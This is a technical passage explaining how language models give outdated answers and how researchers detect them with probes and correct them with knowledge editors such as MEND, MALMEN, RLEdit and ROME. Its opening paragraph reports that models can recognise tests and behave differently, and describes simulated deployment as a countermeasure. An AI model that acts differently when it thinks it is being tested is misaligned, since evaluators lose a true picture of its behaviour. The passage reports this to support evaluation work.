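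A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

One response is to make the test look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the rates of unwanted behaviour forecast from simulated use with the rates later seen in real use. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 categories where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Tests built from deliberately challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, so the simulation seems to have resembled ordinary use closely enough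 to avoid being recognised as a test.

### Why confidence does not expose an outdated answer

Since tests before release can't catch everything, it would help to have a warning at the moment when a model gives a doubtful answer. The obvious signal is the model's confidence. A common measure of it is the entropy of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v).$$

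If the model gives one name a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy is about 0.2. If it gives five names equal probability, the entropy is about 1.6. A system could flag every answer whose entropy is above some threshold and look it up.

This can work for questions that the training data barely covers, but it can miss outdated answers. Thousands of training documents may name the former governor of a state and none the new one, so the model gives the former governor a high probability and the entropy is low. Asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree, a method known as semantic entropy, doesn't help either, since the model will give the same outdated name each time. Its confidence reflects how strongly the training text supports an answer, so it stays high after a new governor takes office.

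*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model names a former holder of a post instead of the current one. A check that flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55 per cent of these outdated answers, with rates ranging from 37 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 72 per cent for Qwen 2.5. Nearly a third of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

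### Sorting outdated answers from invented ones

To study the problem, Elbadry and colleagues took questions with dated answers from Wikidata, a public database that often records when someone started and left a post. The 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a sports team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company or other entity. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years with one holder throughout, so that each question has a single correct answer.

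They count a fact as drifted for a given model if its holder changed between the model's knowledge cutoff and April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata. They label a question as drifted if the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the cutoff, so the same question can count as drifted for an older model but not for a newer one. They then compare each model's answer with the full list of past holders, which gives five main categories. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

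| Category | Has the fact drifted? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
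| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Only the answer about Pennsylvania was correct when the model's training data ended. Thomas Tuchel had left Paris before Llama 2's cutoff, so the answer about him was out of date from the start. Such stale-recall answers were slightly more common than obsolete-current ones, with 454 against 396 across the six models. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that training data can contain more old text than new.

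Invented answers were far more common than either, with 2,139 in the confabulation category. Elbadry and colleagues point out that some of these may be correct names of holders that Wikidata lacks or that the matching program failed to recognise. But the models were small, and many of the questions were obscure. A user who asks such a model about a post that has changed hands is more likely to get an invented name than the name of a predecessor.

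### A probe that reads the model's internal numbers

The five categories depend on knowing the right answer, which a system in use doesn't have. Elbadry and colleagues therefore asked whether the numbers inside the model indicate that a fact has drifted, even when the answer itself gives no sign of it. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. They recorded this list $h$ at the start of the model's answer and trained a linear probe on it:

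$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the sum into a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the probe predicts that the fact has drifted. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. Elbadry and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about the same fact on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe could have memorised which posts had changed hands.

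They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen drifted question a higher score than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the probe ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly.

The probe could use the year in a question to rule out drift in many cases, because the correct answer to a question about 2014 can't be someone who took office after 2022. To remove this shortcut, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the model's cutoff year. The AUROC fell by 0.09 on average, which suggests that the probe had relied partly on the year.

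| Model | Weights (billions) | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 7 | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Even among later years, a question about 2026 is more likely to have drifted than one about 2023, so Elbadry and colleagues also removed the time expressions from the questions. The average AUROC across the five models they tried fell only from 0.919 to 0.881.

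Earlier methods based on confidence, agreement between answers or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task, hardly better than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because these methods were designed to find wrong or uncertain answers, and many wrong answers have nothing to do with drift. Of Llama 2's 3,511 answers, only 279 were in the stable-correct category, while 1,611 were wrong answers about facts that had not changed. The task gives no credit for correctly flagging those wrong answers as doubtful, because the facts haven't drifted. Elbadry and colleagues attribute most of the gap to confident outdated answers, but these counts suggest that errors about unchanged facts explain a good part of it too. They say the comparison isn't meant to rank the methods, but it does show that uncertainty and drift are different, and that a system that measures only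 uncertainty will miss much of the drift.

A second probe, trained only on drifted questions, separated stale-recall answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This distinction could help in choosing a repair, since an outdated name shows that the model has a fact to replace, while an invented one suggests that it has none. The result for Qwen 2.5 is uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers.

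### What the probe can and can't detect

A probe can find facts that changed after the training data ended, even though the weights can't contain an event that hadn't happened yet. This is probably because the hidden state contains clues about how likely a fact was to change, and the probe learns to use them. For example, a football coach who had already lasted four years at a club that usually replaces its coaches after two has probably left.

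Elbadry and colleagues tested a version of this explanation that uses no information from inside the model. They counted how often each post had changed hands per year before the cutoff, called this rate $\rho$, and scored a question about year $t_q$ by

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho (t_q - \tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the cutoff. For a post that changes hands every three years, a question about a date two years after the cutoff gets a score of about 0.49. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.709 on the 92 per cent of questions where the post had changed hands before, better than every confidence method. The probe reached 0.905 on the same questions, so it must use something more than the average rate of change. On the remaining 8 per cent the formula can't rank anything, and the probe reached 0.777.

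The probe also did better on facts that often appear near dates in a large public collection of web text, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter. That collection isn't the training data of any of the six models, but the same facts may tend to appear near dates in the models' own data. If so, the probe is weakest on obscure facts, whose recent changes a model is also least likely to have seen.

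Elbadry and colleagues also asked two models the same questions about posts that had changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of the comparisons. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on the model and not just on the question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that already depended on that model's cutoff. One comparison used 985 questions, roughly half of the 1,994 that concern years after Llama 2's cutoff, so it may well have included facts from the probes' training sets.

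The test on unfamiliar kinds of fact is more convincing. Elbadry and colleagues extended the data to 18 kinds of fact, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when every kind appeared in training. The probe also doesn't need an exact cutoff, which matters because the stated dates can be unreliable. When Elbadry and colleagues assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year either way, and dropped the training facts this made ambiguous, the AUROC was still 0.840.

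To estimate the practical benefit, they simulated a system that can look up only some of its answers. It ranks the questions by drift score, checks the top 20 per cent against Wikidata and keeps the model's own answer for the others. The table gives the share of stale facts that each ranking method would catch.

| Ranking by | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
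| A probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The probe trained on correctness reads the same hidden states and differs only in its training labels, so access to those states isn't enough by itself. The gain in overall accuracy was smaller than the table might suggest. After the lookups, 76.5 per cent of answers were right with the drift probe, 73.0 per cent with entropy and 71.7 per cent with random checks. Thirty-seven per cent of stale facts still got through. The simulation also assumes that every lookup finds the right answer, but web search often doesn't, as the tests on German law showed.

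For posts that had never changed hands before the cutoff, the drift probe caught 48 per cent and entropy 44 per cent. The probe is therefore only slightly better than entropy at catching the departure of a long-serving leader, which may be the kind of change users least expect.

All six models are small, with at most 9 billion weights, and none has a cutoff later than June 2024. It is unknown whether the probe works as well on the much larger models now in use. Running it requires access to the model's hidden states, which usually only the developer has for a closed commercial model. The probe also needs a dated record of past changes to learn from, which is easy to find for coaches and governors. Elbadry and colleagues leave legislation and medical guidelines to later work.

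## How can a trained editor turn one correction into a change of weights?

The simplest way to correct one answer is to fine-tune the model on a single example. For instance, a developer repeats the training step on "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Boris Johnson" until the model gives that answer. This nearly always works for the exact question, but the model often still gets rephrased versions wrong, or its answers to other questions change.

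In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) measured how often fine-tuning a model on one correction changed its other outputs, and how often the correction carried over to rephrased inputs. They used two small models: BERT, which labelled claims from the FEVER dataset as true or false, and BART, which answered questions from the zsRE dataset. For each correction, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model until its output changed or it reached 100 steps. Fine-tuning every layer made all the corrections succeed, but it changed BART's answers to 32 per cent of the other questions. Fine-tuning only the first layer preserved over 99 per cent of BERT's other labels, but the correction carried over to only 42 per cent of rephrased claims.

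Both failures are forms of overfitting, in which a model fits its training example without learning anything more general. The loss contains only one input, and the model has over 100 million weights, so a huge number of weight changes would produce the right answer to that input. The loss doesn't favour the changes that also correct the rephrasings and leave other answers unchanged, so the training is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified.

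The trained editors described below all limit the change in a model's outputs, which preserves its other predictions better than limiting the change in its weights. When De Cao and colleagues limited the total size of the weight change in a version of their own editor, the two models kept only 45 and 47 per cent of their other predictions. A tiny change to an influential weight can alter many outputs, while a large change elsewhere may alter none.

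### Training the model to be editable

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept fine-tuning as the repair and changed the model instead. Their training procedure repeatedly simulates a correction. It gives an example a new label, applies up to ten fine-tuning steps, and measures the result. It then adjusts the weights from before the correction, so that similar corrections will work better in future. The quantity to minimise is

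$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta) + c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the model's main task. The second is positive if the correction hasn't taken effect within the allowed steps, and the third measures how far the correction shifts the model's output probabilities on other inputs. The constants $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ weight the second and third terms.

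They tested this on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, using 1,000 separate corrections with randomly chosen labels. With ordinary training and the least harmful of six standard fine-tuning methods, a correction changed the error rate on the test set by 1.77 percentage points on average. Adding a penalty for changes to the weights that mattered most to the original task reduced this to 1.24 points. Editable training reduced it to 0.86 points and left the error rate before any correction at 6.3 per cent. A larger $c_{\text{loc}}$ reduced the change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before any correction to 7.2 per cent. In translation from German to English, the method more than halved the loss of quality per correction.

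The drawback is that the developer has to prepare the whole model before anyone finds an error. This preparation made training about 2.5 times slower on the small pictures. For large language models the main obstacle is memory, because the procedure has to work backwards through the simulated fine-tuning and keep a copy of the original model for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues couldn't run it on models with 2.7 billion weights or more. The preparation can also change some of the model's answers before anyone has corrected anything.

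### Predicting the change with a second network

De Cao and colleagues left the model as it was and trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict the weight change. Researchers call a network that produces weights for another network a hypernetwork. This one takes the question, the model's current answer and the new answer, and condenses them into a list of numbers. From that list it computes a change for each table of weights $W$:

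$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big(\hat\alpha \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + \hat\beta\big)$$

Here $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, $\hat\alpha$ is a table with a multiplier for each entry of that gradient, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\hat\beta$ is an additional shift. The factor $\sigma(\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the editor can leave a whole table of weights almost untouched. To keep the editor small, $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are each the product of a column and a row of numbers.

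De Cao and colleagues trained the editor to make the new answer likely for the question and, in one version, for its rephrasings, while limiting how far the output probabilities for other inputs could shift. They tightened this limit by a fifth whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90 per cent of its corrections. The version trained with rephrasings corrected 94 per cent of BART's answers and 91 per cent of the rephrasings. BART kept 98.6 per cent of its other answers, compared with 68 per cent after fine-tuning all layers.

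KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion weights, and its edit success was never above 0.04. They suggest two reasons but did not test either one separately. The first is that the multipliers have the same simple form however much information a correction contains. The second is that the network has to translate words into weight changes, even though the gradient already shows which weights affect the answer.

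### How MEND works

MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues proposed instead, takes the gradient as its input, which is difficult because the gradient is so large. A 10,000 by 10,000 table of weights has a gradient with 100 million entries. Even a very simple network that turned this gradient into an update would need about 2 trillion weights for that one table, roughly 180 times as many as the largest model MEND edited.

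For a single token, however, the gradient is just the product $\delta u^\top$ of the output gradient $\delta$ and the table's input $u$. Each is a list of 10,000 numbers, so 20,000 numbers contain everything in the 100 million entries. With several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products. MEND makes a correction in four steps:

1. It runs the question and the desired answer through the model and records the input $u_i$ to the table at each token $i$.
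2. It computes the loss and works backwards through the model to obtain $\delta_i$ for each token.
3. It rescales $u_i$ and $\delta_i$, joins them into one list $z_i$, and passes this through a small editor network. The output has the same length and splits into two new lists, $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$.
4. It multiplies each new pair, adds up the products and subtracts the result from the weights:

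$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde\delta_i\, \tilde u_i^\top$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a number that MEND learns separately for each layer. The editor network itself has two stages:

$$h = z + \mathrm{Act}\big(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(z) = h + \mathrm{Act}\big(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\big)$$

Each $U$ and $V$ is a long, narrow table, which keeps the number of weights down. Each layer has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$, and layers of the same shape share everything else. Before training, the network returns its input unchanged, so MEND starts out close to an ordinary fine-tuning step and learns to improve on it. Edit success on a difficult text-generation task fell from 0.86 to 0.27 when Mitchell and colleagues started from random values instead, and to 0.02 when they left out the rescaling in step 3. Neither change made much difference on short factual questions.

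Changing the two lists lets MEND control which other questions a correction affects. In ordinary fine-tuning, a correction affects another input $u'$ in proportion to $u \cdot u'$, where $u$ is the input that the corrected question produces. This $u$ includes features shared with most other questions. MEND can replace $u$ with a $\tilde u$ that aligns with the inputs from rephrasings of the question and is nearly at right angles to those from other questions.

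MEND learns which features to keep from two losses. Each training step applies a correction $(x_e, y_e)$ to get the edited weights $\tilde\theta$, and then computes

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

The first loss enforces generality, because $x'_e$ is a rephrasing of the corrected question and $y'_e$ is its answer. The second enforces locality on another, randomly chosen question, $x_{\text{loc}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities are the same before and after the edit and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.8, and an edit about the prime minister lowers it to 0.5. Treating all other answers as one, the divergence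 is about 0.19, even though "Barcelona" may still be the top answer.

The total loss is $0.1\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$. Training changes only the editor's weights, so the model behaves exactly as before until someone makes a correction. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over 10 billion weights.

MEND's locality loss uses questions chosen at random, which are rarely close to the correction. Its training therefore includes few cases like the president and vice president of Mexico, which the edited T5-small confused. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using harder examples.

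### What MEND achieved in 2021

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest models then publicly available. The two GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens, and the "rephrasing" was the same passage with its beginning cut off. The T5 models had to give new answers to zsRE questions. The table shows edit success, which combines results on the corrected input and its rephrasings.

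| Model | Weights (billions) | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with locality loss | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

On GPT-J, MEND also did less damage than fine-tuning, raising perplexity on general web text by 0.031 compared with 0.125. Adding the locality loss to fine-tuning reduced the damage to GPT-Neo but also reduced edit success, since this loss doesn't help with rephrasings.

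On T5-XXL, the only model in the experiments with more than 10 billion weights, plain fine-tuning scored 0.87 against MEND's 0.89, and both lowered accuracy on other questions by less than 0.1 percentage points. These results don't really support the claim in the MEND paper's abstract that it is the only approach that effectives edits models of that size. MEND's clearest advantage on T5-XXL was that it needed one step, while fine-tuning could take up to 100.

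A small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of locality, because an edit can change many answers without lowering overall accuracy much. In De Cao and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning that changed 32 per cent of BART's other answers lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues add that the T5 models may not have been fully trained to answer questions, in which case each edit would also have given them a little more training on the task.

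On models with about 100 million weights, the older methods did well too. Editable training reached an edit success of 0.93 on text generation, compared with 0.86 for MEND. All three trained editors scored at least 0.95 on fact-checking and question answering.

### Many corrections at once

MEND makes several corrections together by computing a weight change for each and adding them up. On BART, its edit success fell from 0.98 for one correction to 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. Edit success fell much faster with editable training, to 0.35 for 25 corrections and 0.11 for 125.

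In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) trace the decline to changes that cancel each other out. As an invented example, suppose two corrections reach a table as inputs $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The first should raise a certain output by 1, and the second should lower it by 1. The changes $S_1 = (1, 0)$ and $S_2 = (-0.8, -0.6)$ each do this exactly when applied alone. But their sum is $(0.2, -0.6)$, which raises the output by only 0.2 for the first input and lowers it by only 0.2 for the second.

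Their editor, MALMEN, has the same kind of network as MEND but looks for one change $S$ that has the right effect on every input:

$$\min_S\; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda \|S\|^2, \qquad S^* = D U^\top (U U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $U$ are the inputs, and the columns of $D$ are the output changes that each correction would make on its own. In the example, with $\lambda = 0$, the solution is $S = (1, -3)$, which changes the outputs by exactly 1 and −1. This solution is also five times as large as the simple sum, so it can disturb unrelated inputs more. The term with $\lambda$, a number that MALMEN learns, discourages large changes.

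With 512 corrections to GPT-2, adding up the changes corrected 52.2 per cent of answers, while the least-squares formula corrected 99.7 per cent. Tan and colleagues then made up to 16,384 corrections to GPT-J. Making all 16,384 took 12.25 hours with MALMEN, including the editor's training, and 33.75 hours with MEMIT. With 8,192 corrections, MALMEN got 99.7 per cent of the exact questions and 92.8 per cent of the rephrasings right. The locality score, which is the share of general questions answered correctly, was 25.1 per cent. GPT-J had no special training to answer these questions, and without its score before editing, it's impossible to tell how much damage the edits did.

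The rephrasings could also have been harder. Tan and colleagues count reversals as equivalent questions, such as asking which country Beijing is the capital of after a correction about the capital of China, but they report that MALMEN can't make this kind of inference.

### One correction after another

Corrections usually arrive over months rather than in one batch. MEND and MALMEN learn from the gradients of the original model, but each edit changes the model and therefore its gradients. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hypernetwork editors tend to fail after about 100 edits in a row.

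Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of corrections, so that it also learns from models that have already been edited. They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent is the editor, an action is a weight change $\Delta_t$, and the reward after correction $t$ is

$$r_t = -\big(L_{\text{base},t} + L_{\text{back},t} + \eta \|\Delta_t\|^2\big).$$

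The term $L_{\text{base},t}$ combines the same two kinds of loss as MEND. $L_{\text{back},t}$ applies both to the previous ten corrections, with less weight on older ones, and the last term penalises large changes. After each sequence, RLEdit adds up the rewards and adjusts the editor by gradient descent. In practice, the training is much like MEND's, extended over many edits.

Li and colleagues made 8,000 zsRE corrections to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, in 400 batches of 20. After the last batch, RLEdit scored 89 per cent on the corrected questions and 87 per cent on rephrasings. MALMEN scored 10 and 9 per cent, and MEND scored zero on both. Retraining MALMEN's editor on the current model after every three batches raised its score on the corrected questions only to 12 per cent, perhaps because the edits had already damaged the model too much.

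Nearly all of RLEdit's advantage comes from training on sequences of corrections. In a test with 2,000 corrections, removing this training cut the score on corrected questions from 88.7 to 0.6 per cent. Removing the review of earlier corrections left that score unchanged and lowered the score on rephrased questions by less than 3 points, although Li and colleagues call the review a key factor in longer sequences.

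Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) retested RLEdit in *HiEdit*, making 8,000 corrections one at a time. The edited model scored 81 per cent on the corrected zsRE questions, but the unedited model had already scored 37 per cent, partly because the test gives credit for each correct token. The locality score rose from 39 per cent before editing to 43 per cent afterwards, which is possible because it measures whether answers are correct rather than whether they stay the same. The edits probably taught the model to give the kind of short answer the test expects, much as Mitchell and colleagues suspected with T5.

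The invented facts in CounterFact are a harder test because the model can't have learned them before editing. RLEdit scored 66 per cent on these when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. When the new answer's tokens had to be the most probable ones, it scored 28 per cent, and the locality score fell from 22 per cent before editing to 11 per cent. HiEdit, Wang and colleagues' own method, adds a network that selects which half of the editable layers to change for each correction. This raised the stricter score only to 32 per cent.

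### The editor's own training data

Each of these editors must be trained on a set of corrections, often a large one, before it can make its first correction. The zsRE collection has 244,173 training examples. The new answers don't have to be true. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples gives Addis Ababa as the birthplace of the writer Ursula K. Le Guin, who was born in Berkeley, California, but it can still teach the editor how to change a person's birthplace. The training corrections must, however, resemble the ones the editor will make later.

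Sinitsin and colleagues measured how much this resemblance matters, using photographs that image classifiers usually get wrong. Without editable training, correcting one photograph changed the error rate on other images by 1.62 percentage points. Training on corrections with random labels reduced the change to 0.31 points, and using labels that followed the pattern of the network's real mistakes reduced it to 0.15. Training on 6,500 of the difficult photographs did no better, at 0.17 points. Training corrections may therefore need to match real ones only roughly, at least for images.

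The evidence for language models is narrower, because the test corrections usually come from the same collection as the training ones. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say that they haven't tried their methods on other kinds of knowledge. An editor for German tenancy law, for example, would have to apply a new rule to recent cases and keep the old rule for earlier ones. Its training set would therefore need pairs of cases that differ only in their date, whereas MEND's locality examples are random questions. If a fault is latent, the developer may not know what kind of correction to prepare for. *UltraEdit*, a 2025 method for repeated editing, avoids this problem because it doesn't use a trained editor.

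## How do methods that locate a fact in the network rewrite it?

Locate-then-edit methods choose the layers where a model seems to recall facts, work out what those layers would have to output for the model to give the new answer, and compute the weight change from a formula. The formula needs only statistics about the layers' usual inputs, which a developer can collect by running ordinary text through the model. These methods don't need the example corrections that trained editors learn from.

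### A layer as a memory

Huang and colleagues treat each column of a feed-forward layer's first table of weights as a separate key. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treat the whole list of numbers that enters the second table as one key, $k$. The second table, $W$, turns this key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the model's hidden state. Just after the model reads the name "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value contains facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

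One table can store many such pairs. If the keys have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, the table

$$W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top + \dots$$

returns exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$, because the product of $k_1$ with every other key is zero. Real keys overlap, so each lookup also brings in a little of the other values, and the best the table can do is keep the total error small. Let $K_0$ be the matrix whose columns are the existing keys, and $V_0$ the matrix of their values. The table with the smallest squared error $\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$ satisfies

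$$W K_0 K_0^\top = V_0 K_0^\top.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that pre-training leaves $W$ in this state. This is a simplification, because training minimises the loss on the next token and does not compare keys with a list of values. The second-moment matrix $C = K_0 K_0^\top$ measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys the model produces when it processes Wikipedia text.

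### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised an experiment called causal tracing to find the layers that matter. They run the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as usual, and the experimenter records all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
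3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at a chosen token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information that the model needs for the answer.

The rise in probability from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that state. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

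They then restored either the feed-forward outputs or the outputs of attention, the mechanism that copies information between tokens, over ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered up to only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. When they held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers had little effect. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to receive information about the subject and look up its properties, before attention copies the relevant one to the end of the sentence.

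These are averages, and individual facts can differ. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Its recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on the word "Electric".

### ROME: writing one fact

Meng and colleagues used this result to build ROME (rank-one model editing), an editor that changes the second table of one middle layer. For example, someone could use ROME to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

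ROME first computes the key by putting each of 50 short random texts in front of the name "Space Needle" and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", adjusting the layer's output rather than the weights. The loss falls as "Paris" becomes more likely, and a second term penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

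The last step is to find a weight change $\Delta W$ that makes the table return $v_*$ for $k$ while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. Because $W$ already has the smallest possible error on those pairs, any change adds exactly $\|\Delta W K_0\|^2$ to the error. The problem is therefore

$$\min_{\Delta W} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta W K_0\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \Delta W\, k = v_* - Wk.$$

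The standard way to handle the condition is to introduce a list of unknown multipliers $\Lambda$, subtract $\Lambda^\top(\Delta W k - v_* + Wk)$ from the quantity to minimise, and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ to zero. This gives

$$\Delta W\, C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

Putting this back into the condition gives $\Lambda\,(k^\top C^{-1} k) = v_* - Wk$, and so

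$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

ROME's update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, like a fine-tuning step on a single token. In fine-tuning, the row is the input itself, while in ROME it is $C^{-1}k$, the key adjusted for the directions that other keys already use.

### A worked example

A two-by-two table can show what the adjustment does. Let the table $W$ be the identity matrix $I$, which returns every key unchanged, and let the subject's key be $k = (1, 0)$. The table returns $(1, 0)$ for this key but should return $(1, 1)$ after the edit, so the correction is $v_* - Wk = (0, 1)$. The table must also return a value for a second key, $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$.

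Suppose first that the editor ignores the existing keys and sets $C = I$. Then $C^{-1}k = (1, 0)$ and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new table returns $(1, 1)$ for $k$, as intended. For $k_2$ it returns $(0.6, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the edit has also added 0.6 of the correction to the other fact's value.

Now let $C = I + 9k_2k_2^\top$, as if the model had met $k_2$ nine times and one key along each axis. The inverse is $I - 0.9\,k_2k_2^\top$, which gives $C^{-1}k = (0.676, -0.432)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 0.676$. The weight change becomes

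$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table still returns $(1, 1)$ for $k$, but for $k_2$ it now returns about $(0.6, 0.89)$. The leak has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.09.

The two keys overlap as much as before, but multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the part of $k$ that points along heavily used directions, so the update relies on what distinguishes $k$ from $k_2$. This protects $k_2$ but shifts some other keys more. For example, a key at right angles to $k_2$, $(0.8, -0.6)$, would shift by 0.8 of the correction without the weighting and shifts by 1.18 with it. ROME moves the damage towards directions that few existing keys use, which helps if the sample of Wikipedia text resembles what users will ask about.

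### What ROME achieved in 2022

Meng and colleagues created the CounterFact collection to test ROME. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both.

By this lenient standard, ROME succeeded on all the edited statements in GPT-2 XL and on 96.4 per cent of the rephrasings. On neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not change, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent, and MEND lowered it to 37.9 per cent.

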